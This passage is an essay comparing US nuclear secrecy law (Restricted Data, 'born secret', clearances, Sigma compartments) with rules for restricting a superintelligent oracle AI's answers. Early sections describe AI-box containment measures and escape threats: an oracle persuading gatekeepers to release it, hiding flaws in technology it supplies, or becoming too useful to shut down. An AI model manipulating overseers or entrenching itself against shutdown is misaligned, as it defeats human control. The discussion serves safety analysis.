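# Nuclear Classification as a Model for Controlling the Answers of a Superintelligent Oracle

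## What is an oracle AI, and why compare its answers with nuclear secrets?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined it in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They studied the design as a way to get some use out of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, without giving it any other power over the world.

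Even if the design works and the oracle's answers are true, some of them could be as dangerous as the plans for a weapon, and somebody would have to decide who may read them. Governments have long made decisions of this sort. The longest-running case is nuclear secrecy in the United States, where Congress put knowledge about atomic weapons under a separate law in 1946. The record of what that law kept secret and what got out anyway is probably the closest thing to evidence on how well controls over an oracle's answers would work.

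### Why confine a system to answers?

The alternatives to an oracle looked worse. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. A superintelligent system with access to a factory would have many physical ways to escape human control. Confining it to a sealed box with a text screen removes at least those.

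The companion paper's more interesting argument is that people could agree more easily on a safe oracle than on a safe autonomous AI. Anyone who builds an autonomous AI has to give it values, and libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each choose different ones. All of them could accept the same description of a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper makes this roughly quantitative with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest full description of a thing. Human values need a much longer description than "stay put and answer accurately", so on this measure a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. The paper warns against taking the estimate too literally, which seems right, since nobody has written out either description.

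Confinement also allows other precautions. Operators can reset the system after each run. They can ask several different oracles, isolated from one another, the same question, so that a lie succeeds only if all of them independently give the same one. They can also check a random sample of answers, chosen after the system has responded so that it cannot predict which ones will be checked.

The agreement argument does not settle who should be allowed to question the oracle. As the paper remarks, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to the design of a safe oracle, but it matters a great deal when deciding who may use one. A system meets the paper's standard of safety if it answers everyone accurately, including a poisoner.

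### Manipulation and dangerous truths

An oracle's answer can do harm in two different ways. One is manipulation, where the system picks its words for their effect on the reader, perhaps to talk an operator into letting it out. The companion paper cites a role-playing experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, each of whom stood to win ten dollars by keeping him in. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of the five games. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they make it hard to assume that a gatekeeper will hold firm. The paper also describes slower routes to harm, such as an oracle that hands over brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or one that becomes so useful to the economy that nobody dares switch it off.

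The other harm involves no deceit. The system has no hidden aim, its answer is accurate, and the reader understands it correctly, but somebody uses it to hurt people. The companion paper briefly acknowledges that answers "might in themselves be dangerous" before turning to the problem of escape. Nuclear secrecy is relevant only to this kind of harm. It offers no way to detect a lying oracle, because the facts it protects are useful to an enemy only if they are correct.

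The distinction is easy to miss because some proposed remedies for manipulation resemble secrecy. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick its answer from a short list that its operators believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". The limit is meant to leave the oracle little room for an argument, a bribe or a threat that could get it released.

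Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, changes the oracle's incentives and puts no limit on the length of its answers. The oracle earns a reward only in rare episodes when nobody sees its answer and an automatic process later scores that answer against what happened. It therefore gains nothing from swaying a reader. Both designs may well do what Armstrong and O'Rourke built them for, but neither makes a true answer less dangerous. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded for accuracy whatever the subject, and a single "yes" can be very useful to someone who wants to know whether a line of attack is feasible.

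The general term comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. The definition deliberately excludes false information. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is plainly dangerous. The hour at which a family will return home is harmless to nearly everyone, but a burglar can use it. The hazard therefore depends on the reader as well as the content, which is the basic case for showing different answers to different people.

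Bostrom also sorts hazards by the form in which the information travels, and three of his types matter for an oracle:

- A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the pathogen sequence or a weapon blueprint.
- An idea hazard lies in a general thought that a capable person can develop alone. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and he adds that the mere demonstration that a bomb is possible can help others to build one.
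- An attention hazard arises when somebody points at facts that are already public and so tells an adversary where to look.

Secrecy can create attention hazards because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. By this reasoning, an oracle that answered almost everything but refused a few questions would reveal which questions are most worth pursuing.

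His paper catalogues these harms, but he says he does not try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. So we need a case in which a government tried secrecy to judge whether it does more good than harm.

### How the United States classifies information

Classification is an official decision, or a legal rule, that only authorised people may share a piece of information. American classification has three levels, which the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines by the damage to national security that an official could reasonably expect from a leak. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". On paper, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage, must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level, and must leave the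 information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

The levels rest on two kinds of authority, presidential orders and statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), presidents since Franklin Roosevelt in 1940 have set the government's general rules by executive order, and a new president can rewrite them. A commission reported in 1997 that every change of party in the White House over the previous fifty years, except Kennedy's, had led to a new order. Congress created separate rules in the Atomic Energy Act for secret nuclear information, which the Act calls "Restricted Data". A president cannot repeal an act of Congress, so the Obama order leaves nuclear data to the Act. It is less clear how far Congress may limit the president's power over secrecy in general, and the Congressional Research Service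 notes that the Supreme Court has never directly settled the question.

Both authorities use the same levels. The Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012), a booklet for newly cleared staff, distinguishes a document's level, which expresses how much damage a leak would do, from its category, which determines whose rules apply. A Secret document about weapon design and a Secret document about a foreign negotiation therefore have the same level but fall under different laws.

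For an oracle, the difference in reach probably matters more than the difference in permanence. The executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. On its face, the order doesn't cover an answer that a private company's system gives to a private customer, however dangerous the answer is. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

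Four more terms come up constantly.

A *clearance* is an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough to see secret information up to a given level. *Need to know* is the further requirement that the person needs the particular information for their work. The Department of Defense's *Classification* (2020), a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, requires both, so neither high office nor a clearance is enough by itself to open a file. A *compartment* is a subdivision of secret information with its own list of permitted readers. The executive order's "special access programs" are similar. Officials may create one when a statute requires it, or when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the ordinary rules for its level would not protect it.

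A *prior restraint* is a government order that stops speech before publication. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, quotes the Supreme Court's rule that any system of prior restraint bears a "heavy presumption" against its validity. Clearances and compartments work on people who have joined the system, and the executive order requires each of them to sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing anything. Prior restraint is the remaining tool for people who never signed, which would include most of an oracle's users.

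Nuclear secrets are a useful comparison because they include facts about nature, which any competent laboratory can investigate. This exposes them to independent rediscovery, which means that somebody else works out the secret without receiving it from those who hold it. Much of what the executive order protects is less exposed because it consists of facts about governments and their dealings, such as military plans, intelligence sources and diplomatic exchanges. Nobody can deduce an informant's name by reasoning alone. An oracle's answers in chemistry, biology or mathematics would have the same weakness as nuclear secrets, and a rival company's oracle might reach them within months.

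### AI systems now produce new answers

For most of the time since 2012, the oracle was a thought experiment. Nobody had a machine that could settle questions the best human experts couldn't, so nobody had to decide what to do with the results. In 2026, AI became able to settle such questions in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight bound on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A group of independent mathematicians checked it with several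 programs and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

Claude was not strictly an oracle here, because Alpöge guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes him steering it from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the result resembles an oracle's answer, because mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without yet knowing why. Romero (2026) points out in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that no version of the proof exists that a human can follow. Alpöge's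 attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Machine checking of this kind removes much of the worry about manipulation, at least for questions that people can state formally, because persuasion has no effect on a proof checker. It does not make dangerous truths any safer, and it may even make them more dangerous, because a reader can rely on a result without understanding it or trusting its source. Such a result would also be hard to classify. The executive order calls for the official to describe the damage that a leak would cause, which is difficult when no one has understood the result's 17 million lines.

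The Riemann proof shows capability but is hardly a hazard in itself. There was also a dispute in 2026 over cryptographic weaknesses that AI systems had found, and the harm from publishing those is much easier to imagine.

AI systems are also starting to produce answers inside the classification system. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If one of those systems paraphrases a secret document, the existing rules are easy to apply, because the executive order on classification treats the new text as derivative and carries the old markings forward. A discovery is harder to handle because it doesn't restate anything already classified, so an official with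 written authority has to make a new decision. If a contractor without that authority produces something that seems to need secrecy, the order requires the contractor to protect it and send it to the right agency, which then has 30 days to decide. That timetable may work for people who write reports, but it probably won't work for a system that produces new results every day.

The government has so far asked for less outside those networks. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. Developers may voluntarily give the government limited access to a model before release and work with it to choose trusted early-access partners. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence or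 to clear a model with officials first.

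## How does nuclear information become secret, and how does it stop being secret?

Physicists kept the first American nuclear secrets without any request from the government. Experiments in Berlin in December 1938 showed that neutrons could split the uranium atom, and within months many physicists saw that this might make a bomb possible. Some who had fled Europe for the United States feared that Germany would build one first. In February 1939 one of them, Leo Szilard at Columbia University, began urging colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their papers on fission.

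The plan failed at first. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, most American and British physicists were willing to take part, and the editors of the main journals agreed to accept papers and print them later, so that authors kept the credit for their discoveries. But Szilard's circle had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and some Americans saw no need for secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on the government's uranium committee told the scientists that the government would do nothing and that they should impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a review committee under the National Research Council. Its members read fission papers before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers, on the understanding that journals would eventually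 print them with their original dates.

One of the papers that American scientists withheld in 1940 probably mattered a good deal. It reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Quist judges that if the Germans had learned of the American result, their programme "might have been significantly different". Secrecy succeeded here, but with luck, because the Americans could withhold the figure that would have exposed the mistake but could not stop anyone in Germany from measuring carbon correctly.

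Other attempts to withhold research were less successful. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on making plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb. Shortly afterwards, the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on a neighbouring element that hinted at the same idea, and British scientists were irritated enough to protest through their embassy. A Soviet specialist noticed that American journals carried few articles on the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941, and concluded from this that the United States had made the subject secret.

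### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

After the war Congress had to decide how much of this knowledge should stay secret. Senator McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators could not draw the line between the two. One witness told the Senate committee that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada arrived early in 1946, while Congress was still working on the bill. The Act that became law on 1 August 1946 controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

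The historian Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data*, a history of nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) that about three people probably wrote and proofread the crucial clause.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the first Act and is still in force. Congress wanted private companies to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new Act therefore made it easier to release information, but it hardly changed the definition of what was secret in the first place.

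### What counts as Restricted Data?

Section 2014(y) of Title 42 (*The Public Health and Welfare*) of the US Code defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects, with one exception. Title 42 also defines some of the terms used in that definition.

1. *The "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons".* An atomic weapon is any device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. A missile or aircraft that carries the device doesn't count if it is separable. "Design" covers plans and drawings, the information in them, and the research data that bear on that information.
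2. *The "production of special nuclear material".* This means chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion.
3. *The "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy".* This is the subject matter of nuclear power.

The exception is for data that officials have declassified or removed from the category under section 2162.

The definition depends entirely on subject matter. Information can meet it even if a leak would do no damage, the government doesn't own the information and nobody has stamped a document. Taken literally, the third part covers every civilian power reactor. Engineers can study reactors openly because officials have released that information, which the statute treats as secret until they do. The definition therefore covers far too much and relies on the exception to release most of it.

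This is the origin of the phrase "born secret", or "born classified". Information that meets the definition is Restricted Data from the moment somebody produces it, without any decision by an official. Under the executive order that governs ordinary secrets, an official must first decide that the information needs protection. If nobody makes a decision, an ordinary fact therefore stays open, while a nuclear fact stays secret. Ordinary secrets can also lapse on a set date, but the regulations forbid automatic declassification of documents that contain Restricted Data.

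In practice, the Department of Energy, which inherited these powers from the Atomic Energy Commission, has softened the doctrine. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is only presumed secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director can classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and can't do so if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be secret.

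These rules are hard to reconcile with the statute. Commenting on the 1998 rules, Quist pointed out that if the law has already made the information secret, the official can only be deciding whether to declassify it immediately. He doubted that the Act allowed officials to use "significant doubt" as the test for that decision.

Quist also found an exception that may be more useful for thinking about oracles. Government notices from 1967 and 1972 let researchers work openly on new methods of separating isotopes, the process used to enrich uranium, until the work showed "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. The information became classified at that point, which Quist jokingly calls its "adolescence".

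### Release, punishment and injunctions

Section 2162 requires officials to work out "from time to time" which Restricted Data they can publish without "undue risk", to declassify it, and to keep the whole category under continuous review. The 1946 test was stricter and allowed only publication that would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Almost any disclosure might have some adverse effect, so the change to "undue risk" gave officials more room for judgement. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the U.S. Code requires the Departments of Energy and Defense to agree, and the president decides if they can't.

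Section 2274 makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data, whether held "lawfully or unlawfully", but only if the person has a certain intent or belief. Someone who intends to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the intentional offence carried a possible death penalty until 1969.

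A lesser offence also applies to insiders. Under section 2277 of the U.S. Code, present and former officials, service members, contractors and licensees commit a crime if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, whatever their motive. Anyone who conspires to pass on or receive the data also commits this crime. The maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine.

According to Quist's summary of the law, a private person may generate Restricted Data but may not communicate it to people without authority to receive it. The criminal sections are narrower. An outsider who acts alone, with no harmful intent and no reason to expect harm, doesn't seem to commit either offence. How much this protects an author depends on what counts as "reason to believe", since foreign governments can read anything in print.

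Section 2280 of the U.S. Code lets the government act before a crime occurs. When officials judge that somebody "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order to stop it. The court may grant the order if officials show that the violation has happened or is about to happen. Such an order against a publisher is a prior restraint, and the government tested that use of the section in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive* magazine.

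### When a private person produces the secret

Because the definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention ownership, it also covers information produced by people who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Quist notes that someone without a clearance could therefore create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

For decades officials mostly handled such cases by asking for voluntary cooperation. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to give up their private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and all four complied. *The Progressive* refused, and by Quist's account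 it is the only unwilling private party the government has taken to court over Restricted Data.

Public interest groups objected to the idea of privately generated Restricted Data, and the Department of Energy responded with a rule in 1998. According to Secrecy News (2001), the rule allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify such information. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette.

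The department first used the rule on a process called SILEX, short for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (Aftergood, 2007) reports that Australian scientists developed it in 1992. It could enrich uranium for power plants, and officials worried that it could do the same for weapons. On 26 June 2001, the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that the Secretary had classified some of the private information about SILEX as Restricted Data. An official told Secrecy News that the decision had been reached through a "non-adversarial" process and that the owners would not contest it.

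The owners of SILEX may well have wanted to keep a commercially valuable process confidential anyway, so the case doesn't show what would happen to an inventor who wanted to publish. There are also very few other cases to look at. Aftergood first described SILEX as unique, but Secrecy News later corrected this because the director of the department's Office of Classification could recall at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology.

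The 1998 rule also brings private information closer to the ordinary system. Under the statute, a private discovery that fits the definition is secret at once, but under the rule it seems to become secret when the Secretary signs. The statute presumably prevails if the two conflict, but a private researcher who reads the rule could reasonably think that nothing is secret until an official acts.

Even if the public notice reveals no details, any foreign enrichment programme can learn from it that American officials think a particular process could work. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. It is hard to see how the department could avoid it without classifying private work and not announcing it, which would be worse for the people who have to obey.

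Because these protections are in a regulation, the Department of Energy can change them without going to Congress. In May 2026 its *Zero-Based Regulating* set expiry dates for a long list of department rules. The nuclear classification rules would have lapsed after five years unless the department renewed them. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after receiving adverse comments, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a companion proposal with the same aim is still pending. If the rules lapsed, the born-secret definition would remain in force without the requirement for the Secretary's signature.

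### Guides and classifiers

An engineer writing a report can't easily tell what is secret from a definition as broad as "all data concerning" nuclear weapons, so the department turns the definition into instructions in stages.

The regulations list six areas that are generally Restricted Data, such as detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear materials. Another fourteen are generally unclassified, including basic science, civilian power reactors apart from enrichment, and general descriptions of how production processes work. When new information comes up, the director of the Office of Classification starts from these presumptions, then weighs seven criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations. Most concern harm, such as help to a foreign weapons programme or to terrorists. Two concern the benefits of publication, and the remaining one is whether the information is already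 so widely known that classifying it would "cast doubt on the credibility of classification programs".

The results go into *classification guides*. A guide is a detailed list of pieces of information that gives the status of each one and, if it is secret, its level and category. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that a small committee of physicists from universities and the national laboratories wrote the guide for laser fusion. They wanted the science to develop openly but did not want its weapons implications to circulate.

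Specially trained staff called Restricted Data Derivative Classifiers then apply the guides to documents. They may work only in subjects where they have expertise. Employees with access to Restricted Data must send them anything that might contain it. A classifier can mark a document as secret by following a guide, but needs separately delegated authority to declassify it. The department reviews its own guides at least every five years.

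The system has some checks against abuse. Officials may not use Restricted Data rules to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Anyone with access to the information can challenge its classification, and the agency must give a first response within 60 days. Outsiders can also propose declassifying something, though they have to describe information they aren't allowed to see.

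Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify information, although officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative enough. Staff who notice apparent Restricted Data in a newspaper must not confirm it or comment on its accuracy, because a reader who doesn't know whether a published claim is right would learn a lot from an expert's reaction.

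### How information gets out of the category

During the war, officials treated everything in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, as secret. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that people gave little thought to principles for classifying nuclear information until they had to decide what to release, near the end of the war and shortly after. Some of the project's top scientists drew up the first principles, mainly in a committee formed in 1945 under Richard Tolman, a physicist and chemist at the California Institute of Technology who had helped to run wartime research. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the whole classification system was based on guidelines from about seven people.

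The largest releases came after the 1954 Act, when the government wanted industry to develop nuclear power and hoped to influence other countries' programmes. From 1955 to 1978 officials declassified a great deal, and some of it turned out to be more useful to foreign weapons programmes than they had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to concern about these releases. Under the prevailing interpretation of the Act, officials could not reclassify Restricted Data once they had released it. In 1981 Congress worked around this limit by creating a category called "Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information", which lets the department restrict some unclassified information, including some that it had already declassified.

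Information can also leave the category without becoming public. If the Energy and Defense departments agree that some data relates mainly to the military use of weapons and that ordinary defence secrecy can protect it, they move it to a category called *Formerly Restricted Data*. The name has confused many people, because the information is still secret. Soldiers can see it with a military clearance, without the special clearance for nuclear information. Officials can make a similar transfer for intelligence about foreign nuclear programmes. Originally these transfers could not be reversed, but in 2013 Congress amended section 2162 to let officials return some of the data to the stricter category.

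The most dramatic declassification came under Hazel O'Leary, Secretary of Energy from 1993 to 1997. She released a complete list of American nuclear tests and their yields, the size of the stocks of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and most of the secret research on one approach to fusion power. A reviewer of Wellerstein's book for the Federation of American Scientists, who was peripherally involved in her programme and is openly sympathetic to it, calls it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the government published its first official account of the bomb project in 1945. At the time, a *Washington Times* columnist compared her first press conference to the attack on Pearl Harbor.

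Congress then moved to restrict access again through the Kyl-Lott Amendment, part of a defence bill that President Clinton signed in October 1998. According to the History News Network, the amendment authorised the Department of Energy to remove sensitive documents related to weapon design from public collections. The facts that O'Leary had announced stayed public because they could no longer be made secret, but the FAS reviewer concedes that her successors behaved more like her predecessors than like her. The reviewer concludes that the choice of Secretary matters more than the wording of the rules. That seems right, because under the statute information stays secret unless someone decides to release it.

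### Does the government classify too much?

Some nuclear information is almost certainly kept secret unnecessarily, but the evidence consists mostly of examples and doesn't give a reliable percentage. For instance, the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, published a set of refusals to release information that it considered questionable and in some cases "silly".

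Wellerstein's experience is more informative because he could compare two reviewers' decisions about the same document. When he requested a classification guide, the government sent him two copies, each censored by a different person. They had removed slightly different parts, so he could sometimes read the whole text by combining the copies. Both reviewers had presumably worked from the same rules, so the difference came from individual judgement. The deleted material was usually dull. He compared it to one reviewer hiding that a nozzle measures 0.5 millimetres and another hiding that it could also be 0.6.

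He also told D'Agostino that people inside the system are bad at knowing what is already public, because few of them have ever looked. Some classified facts are on Wikipedia. Much of what remains secret is secret only because no reviewer has read it. Records are secret by default, and reviewers have examined only a small fraction of the classified ones.

Wellerstein thinks that each decision to keep a fact secret is fairly reasonable on its own. Releasing one technical fact might slightly help a field of physics, but in the worst case it might help a hostile state build a bomb, and no one can take it back. An official who waits a few more years loses very little. But making the same choice thousands of times leaves an enormous collection of mostly unimportant secrets and discourages people from discussing nuclear policy at all.

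There is also evidence that the government sometimes released too much. Officials came to regret some of the releases between 1955 and 1978, which is part of the reason for later caution. A government can publish an unnecessary secret at any time, so it has good reason to keep many of them to avoid a few releases it would regret. The nuclear system may still have kept too many. Wellerstein thinks nuclear secrets are probably worth much less than the system's rules imply.

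### The same rule applied to an oracle's answers

Suppose a legislature copied the form of the nuclear statute for an oracle. It might define "Restricted Answers" as all answers concerning (1) the design, manufacture or use of weapons capable of mass killing, (2) the production of the materials that such weapons require, or (3) methods of disabling essential computer systems, except for answers that officials have released. (Whether the existing Act already covers nuclear answers from a machine is a separate legal question.)

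Classifying information from the moment it is created would work well for an oracle, because dangerous answers would have legal protection while they waited for officials to read them. As with nuclear information, the rule would apply to private companies as well as the government.

The main drawback is the queue, because every harmless answer on a listed subject would also wait for release. The nuclear backlog built up even though people had to write the documents by hand. Guides would help with routine questions, and software could probably apply many of them. They would help least with discoveries, which guide writers can't list in advance and which are the main reason to build an oracle.

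Several words in the clause would need careful definition.

The nuclear statute can use the word "concerning" because two of its three subjects involve a short list of unusual materials, so few people do research on them by accident. Mathematics has no such boundary. A result about prime numbers might have nothing to do with computer security until somebody notices a connection. The nuclear rules presume that mathematics, chemistry and biology are unclassified, and some of an oracle's most dangerous answers might come from those fields.

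The nuclear regulations define information as facts, data or knowledge, separate from the document that contains them, so a paraphrase is as secret as the original. It would make sense for an oracle's rules to define "answer" the same way. The definition would also have to state whether partial answers and refusals count.

An answer could count as generated when the system works it out internally, when the system writes it to a file, or when a person first reads it. If internal computation is enough, the machine contains secrets, and the engineers who maintain it may need clearances. If a person has to read the answer first, it has no protection until somebody has already seen it.

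Whether a communication violates Section 2274 depends on what the person intends or has reason to believe. A company whose oracle automatically answers thousands of customers may have no belief about a particular answer, so a legislature would have to decide whether running the service is enough to make the company responsible.

Congress left the meaning of "undue risk" to the judgement of officials who had weapons programmes and decades of experience to draw on. Nobody has comparable experience with the answers of a superintelligence, so the first officials would be guessing, and the asymmetry that Wellerstein describes would push them to keep almost everything secret.

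A legislature could reduce the queue by copying the exception for isotope separation, which would leave a whole subject open until the results showed real potential for harm. Laboratory work usually reaches that point after a long, visible period, so officials have time to notice it approaching. An oracle might reach it in one answer, and the customer would have read the result before any official knew it existed.

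## How do clearances and compartments decide who may know?

Once a report is classified, further rules determine who may read it. Suppose an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories writes about a weakness in a device that stops people from setting off an American nuclear weapon without authority. Two Department of Energy orders, both issued on 5 August 2026, govern most of what happens next. *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) contains the general rules, and *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) adds stricter ones for subjects like this.

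### One document, from author to reader

A derivative classifier first gives the draft its level and category, for example Secret and Restricted Data. Somebody must also check whether the contents belong in a compartment. Weaknesses of this kind belong in one, so the report gets an extra marking on its first page and a distinctive cover sheet warning people that they need special authorisation to read further.

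Now an engineer at Los Alamos asks to see it. She needs a clearance, and the Department of Energy grants two kinds. A Q clearance covers weapon data at every level. An L clearance covers Confidential data, as well as Formerly Restricted Data up to Secret, but it doesn't cover Secret Restricted Data. Military staff use their own department's clearances, along with a briefing on nuclear information. The order sets out who qualifies for what, before any compartment applies:

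| Weapon data | Q | L | Military Top Secret | Military Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, or Secret Formerly Restricted Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret Restricted Data, except critical design information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret, except critical design information | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Critical design information | Yes | No | Only with a further briefing | No |

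"Critical design information" is the military's term for data showing how a bomb or warhead works. It excludes data about the parts that service personnel set, maintain, test or replace, so a maintenance crew can do its job without learning the design.

The second row is odd because a soldier with a Secret clearance can qualify for Secret Restricted Data and an L holder can't. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, puts both clearances in the same tier of background investigation, so the two people may have passed the same check. The difference in access isn't due to a more thorough investigation of the soldier.

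Our Los Alamos engineer has the required Q clearance, but she must also show a need to know, which the Department of Energy defines as requiring specific information "in order to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function". For the most sensitive subjects, she needs a general reason to work with that kind of data before a coordinator at her site will authorise her, and then a specific reason for each document or technical conversation.

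The sender has to confirm all this before the report leaves Sandia, and also check that the receiving site is approved and has suitable storage. So a colleague often makes the final decision about access. A security office can verify a clearance from a database, but only someone who understands the work can judge whether an engineer needs a particular report.

Top Secret weapon data is "accountable", meaning the site must track each item. The two orders don't require this for Secret data, but anyone who removes the compartmented parts of a document must leave an auditable record of the change. An oracle could improve on this by automatically recording every question and every reader.

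### The Sigma categories

The Energy Department calls its compartments for weapon data "Sigmas". There are three active ones:

- *Sigma 14* covers the ways in which somebody could use an American nuclear weapon without authority, or prevent its authorised use. The Sandia report belongs here.
- *Sigma 15* covers the design and function of the systems that control a weapon's use.
- *Sigma 20* covers "crude, simple, or innovative" designs for improvised nuclear devices and the ways to make them. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Counterterrorism*, the order that governs this category, limits design-related work to sites that a named official has approved.

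The 2020 Department of Defense handbook lists a fourth, Sigma 18, which the Energy Department abolished in August 2026. It covered information that would help another country build a credible weapon from a proven American design with little or no testing. That sounds like the most dangerous material, and the order gives no reason for dropping the category. The information is still secret but no longer has its own compartment. Reading Restricted Data on weapon design still requires a Q clearance or its military equivalent.

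The department had already abolished ten other Sigmas in 2011, including one for the size of the stockpile and one for the logistics of nuclear tests. The three that remain all protect information that a terrorist group or a rogue insider could use without a national weapons programme. This may be a coincidence, but it would be sensible to reserve compartments for such information, because they take a lot of work to run. Before a laboratory sends out an old report, for example, somebody has to reread it for Sigma content and update its markings.

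### General Groves's compartments

Civilian scientists introduced compartments into American science before the Army did, though people often blame the Army. The National Defense Research Committee, which some of the country's leading scientists ran from June 1940, gave each person only the secret information "needed for the performance of the particular tasks" assigned to them. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, these scientists wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later decided that such rigid compartments had been unnecessary, though he thought they had probably made the services more willing to share information early on.

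The Manhattan Project had little existing practice to copy. Michael Falcone, a reviewer in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), notes that the American state had almost no framework for secrecy until the 1940s. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge of the project in 1942, testified that he had never dealt with security matters before.

Groves enforced need to know strictly and extended the principle to purchasing and construction. The project split its orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could guess the purpose, and it also split up the blueprints of its production plants.

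Groves had reasons besides security for using compartments. He told a hearing in 1954 that he had kept even the heads of his laboratories from seeing the whole project because they would be "frittering from one thing to another". His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later wrote that secrecy was essential to prevent interference with a command like Groves's. Compartments kept scientists on task and outsiders away, so a manager might want them even without a threat of spying.

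### What the compartments cost

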